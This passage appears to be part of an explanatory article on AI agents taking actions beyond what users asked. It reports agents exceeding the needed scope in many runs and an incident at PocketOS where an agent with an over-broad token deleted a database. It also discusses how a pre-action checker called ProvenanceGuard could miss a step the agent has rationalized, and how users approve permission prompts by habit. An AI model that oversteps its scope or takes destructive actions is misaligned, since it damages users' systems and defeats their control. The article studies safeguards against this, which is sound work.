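Fuller instructions have the largest measured effect, but users can't tell the agent that timed-out payments usually succeed if they don't know it themselves. Naming the target is more practical, since the administrator knows which branch she means. Asking questions can help an agent understand the user's goals, and the choice of harness affects how often it asks. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex harness, compared with 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from an explicit tool for asking the user.

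ProvenanceGuard uses a language model to check an agent's action before the action changes anything. It checks whether the chosen tool suits the intended step, whether values such as names and amounts come from the request or from earlier results, and whether the request leaves only one reasonable thing to do. If a user tells the agent to request $30 from Daniel, the first check should catch an attempt to send him money, and the second should catch a request for $300. If the user says only to "handle" a bill and the agent tries to pay it, the third check should block the payment until the user confirms. The evaluation compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt asking a model whether the action was misaligned, and averaged the results over 11 models.

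The method catches assumptions that an agent adds to a request, but it is less suited to catching requirements that the request omits. The payment-retry module would probably pass, because the user explicitly asked for it. The first check also accepts the agent's own account of what a step is for, so it may miss an unnecessary step that the agent has rationalized. The third check is less vulnerable to this because the model performing it doesn't see the proposed action, but it may be too strict for ordinary use. "Free up disk space" permits many reasonable first steps, and a checker that accepts only one would interrupt constantly.

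Interruptions are useful only if the person reads them. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that users of its Claude Code tool approve 93% of permission prompts. Many may approve by habit, though a careful user might approve just as many. Suppose 1% of an agent's jobs contain a misaligned action, and ProvenanceGuard performs as it did on the second benchmark. In 1,000 jobs, it would interrupt about 8 of the 10 bad ones and about 129 of the 990 good ones. A user who judged every interruption correctly would then approve 94% of them. The simpler single-prompt judge would interrupt about 7 bad jobs and 309 good ones. A tired user who approved 93% of prompts at random would, on average, block fewer than one of the 8 bad jobs that ProvenanceGuard had interrupted.

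Restricted permissions don't depend on the user's attention or on the agent's inferences. Ji and colleagues recommend them, along with human approval for risky operations, but tested neither. Their results give some indirect support for restricting permissions, because keeping agents away from shared systems would remove the tasks on which they did worst. On two types of task that ran through shared systems, such as traffic routing and alerting, agents exceeded the necessary scope in 59.8% and 77.2% of runs. On tasks that changed a single object, such as an issue or a build folder, they did so in 14.4% to 37.6% of runs, depending on the type of task.

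At PocketOS, the token gave the agent permissions across all environments, and Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Tom's Hardware reports that Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent, and called for stricter confirmations and tokens with limited scope. A token that worked only in staging would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed about the volume. To issue one, Crane would have needed to know only that this job should not affect anything outside staging, without foreseeing that an agent might delete a database to fix a login problem.
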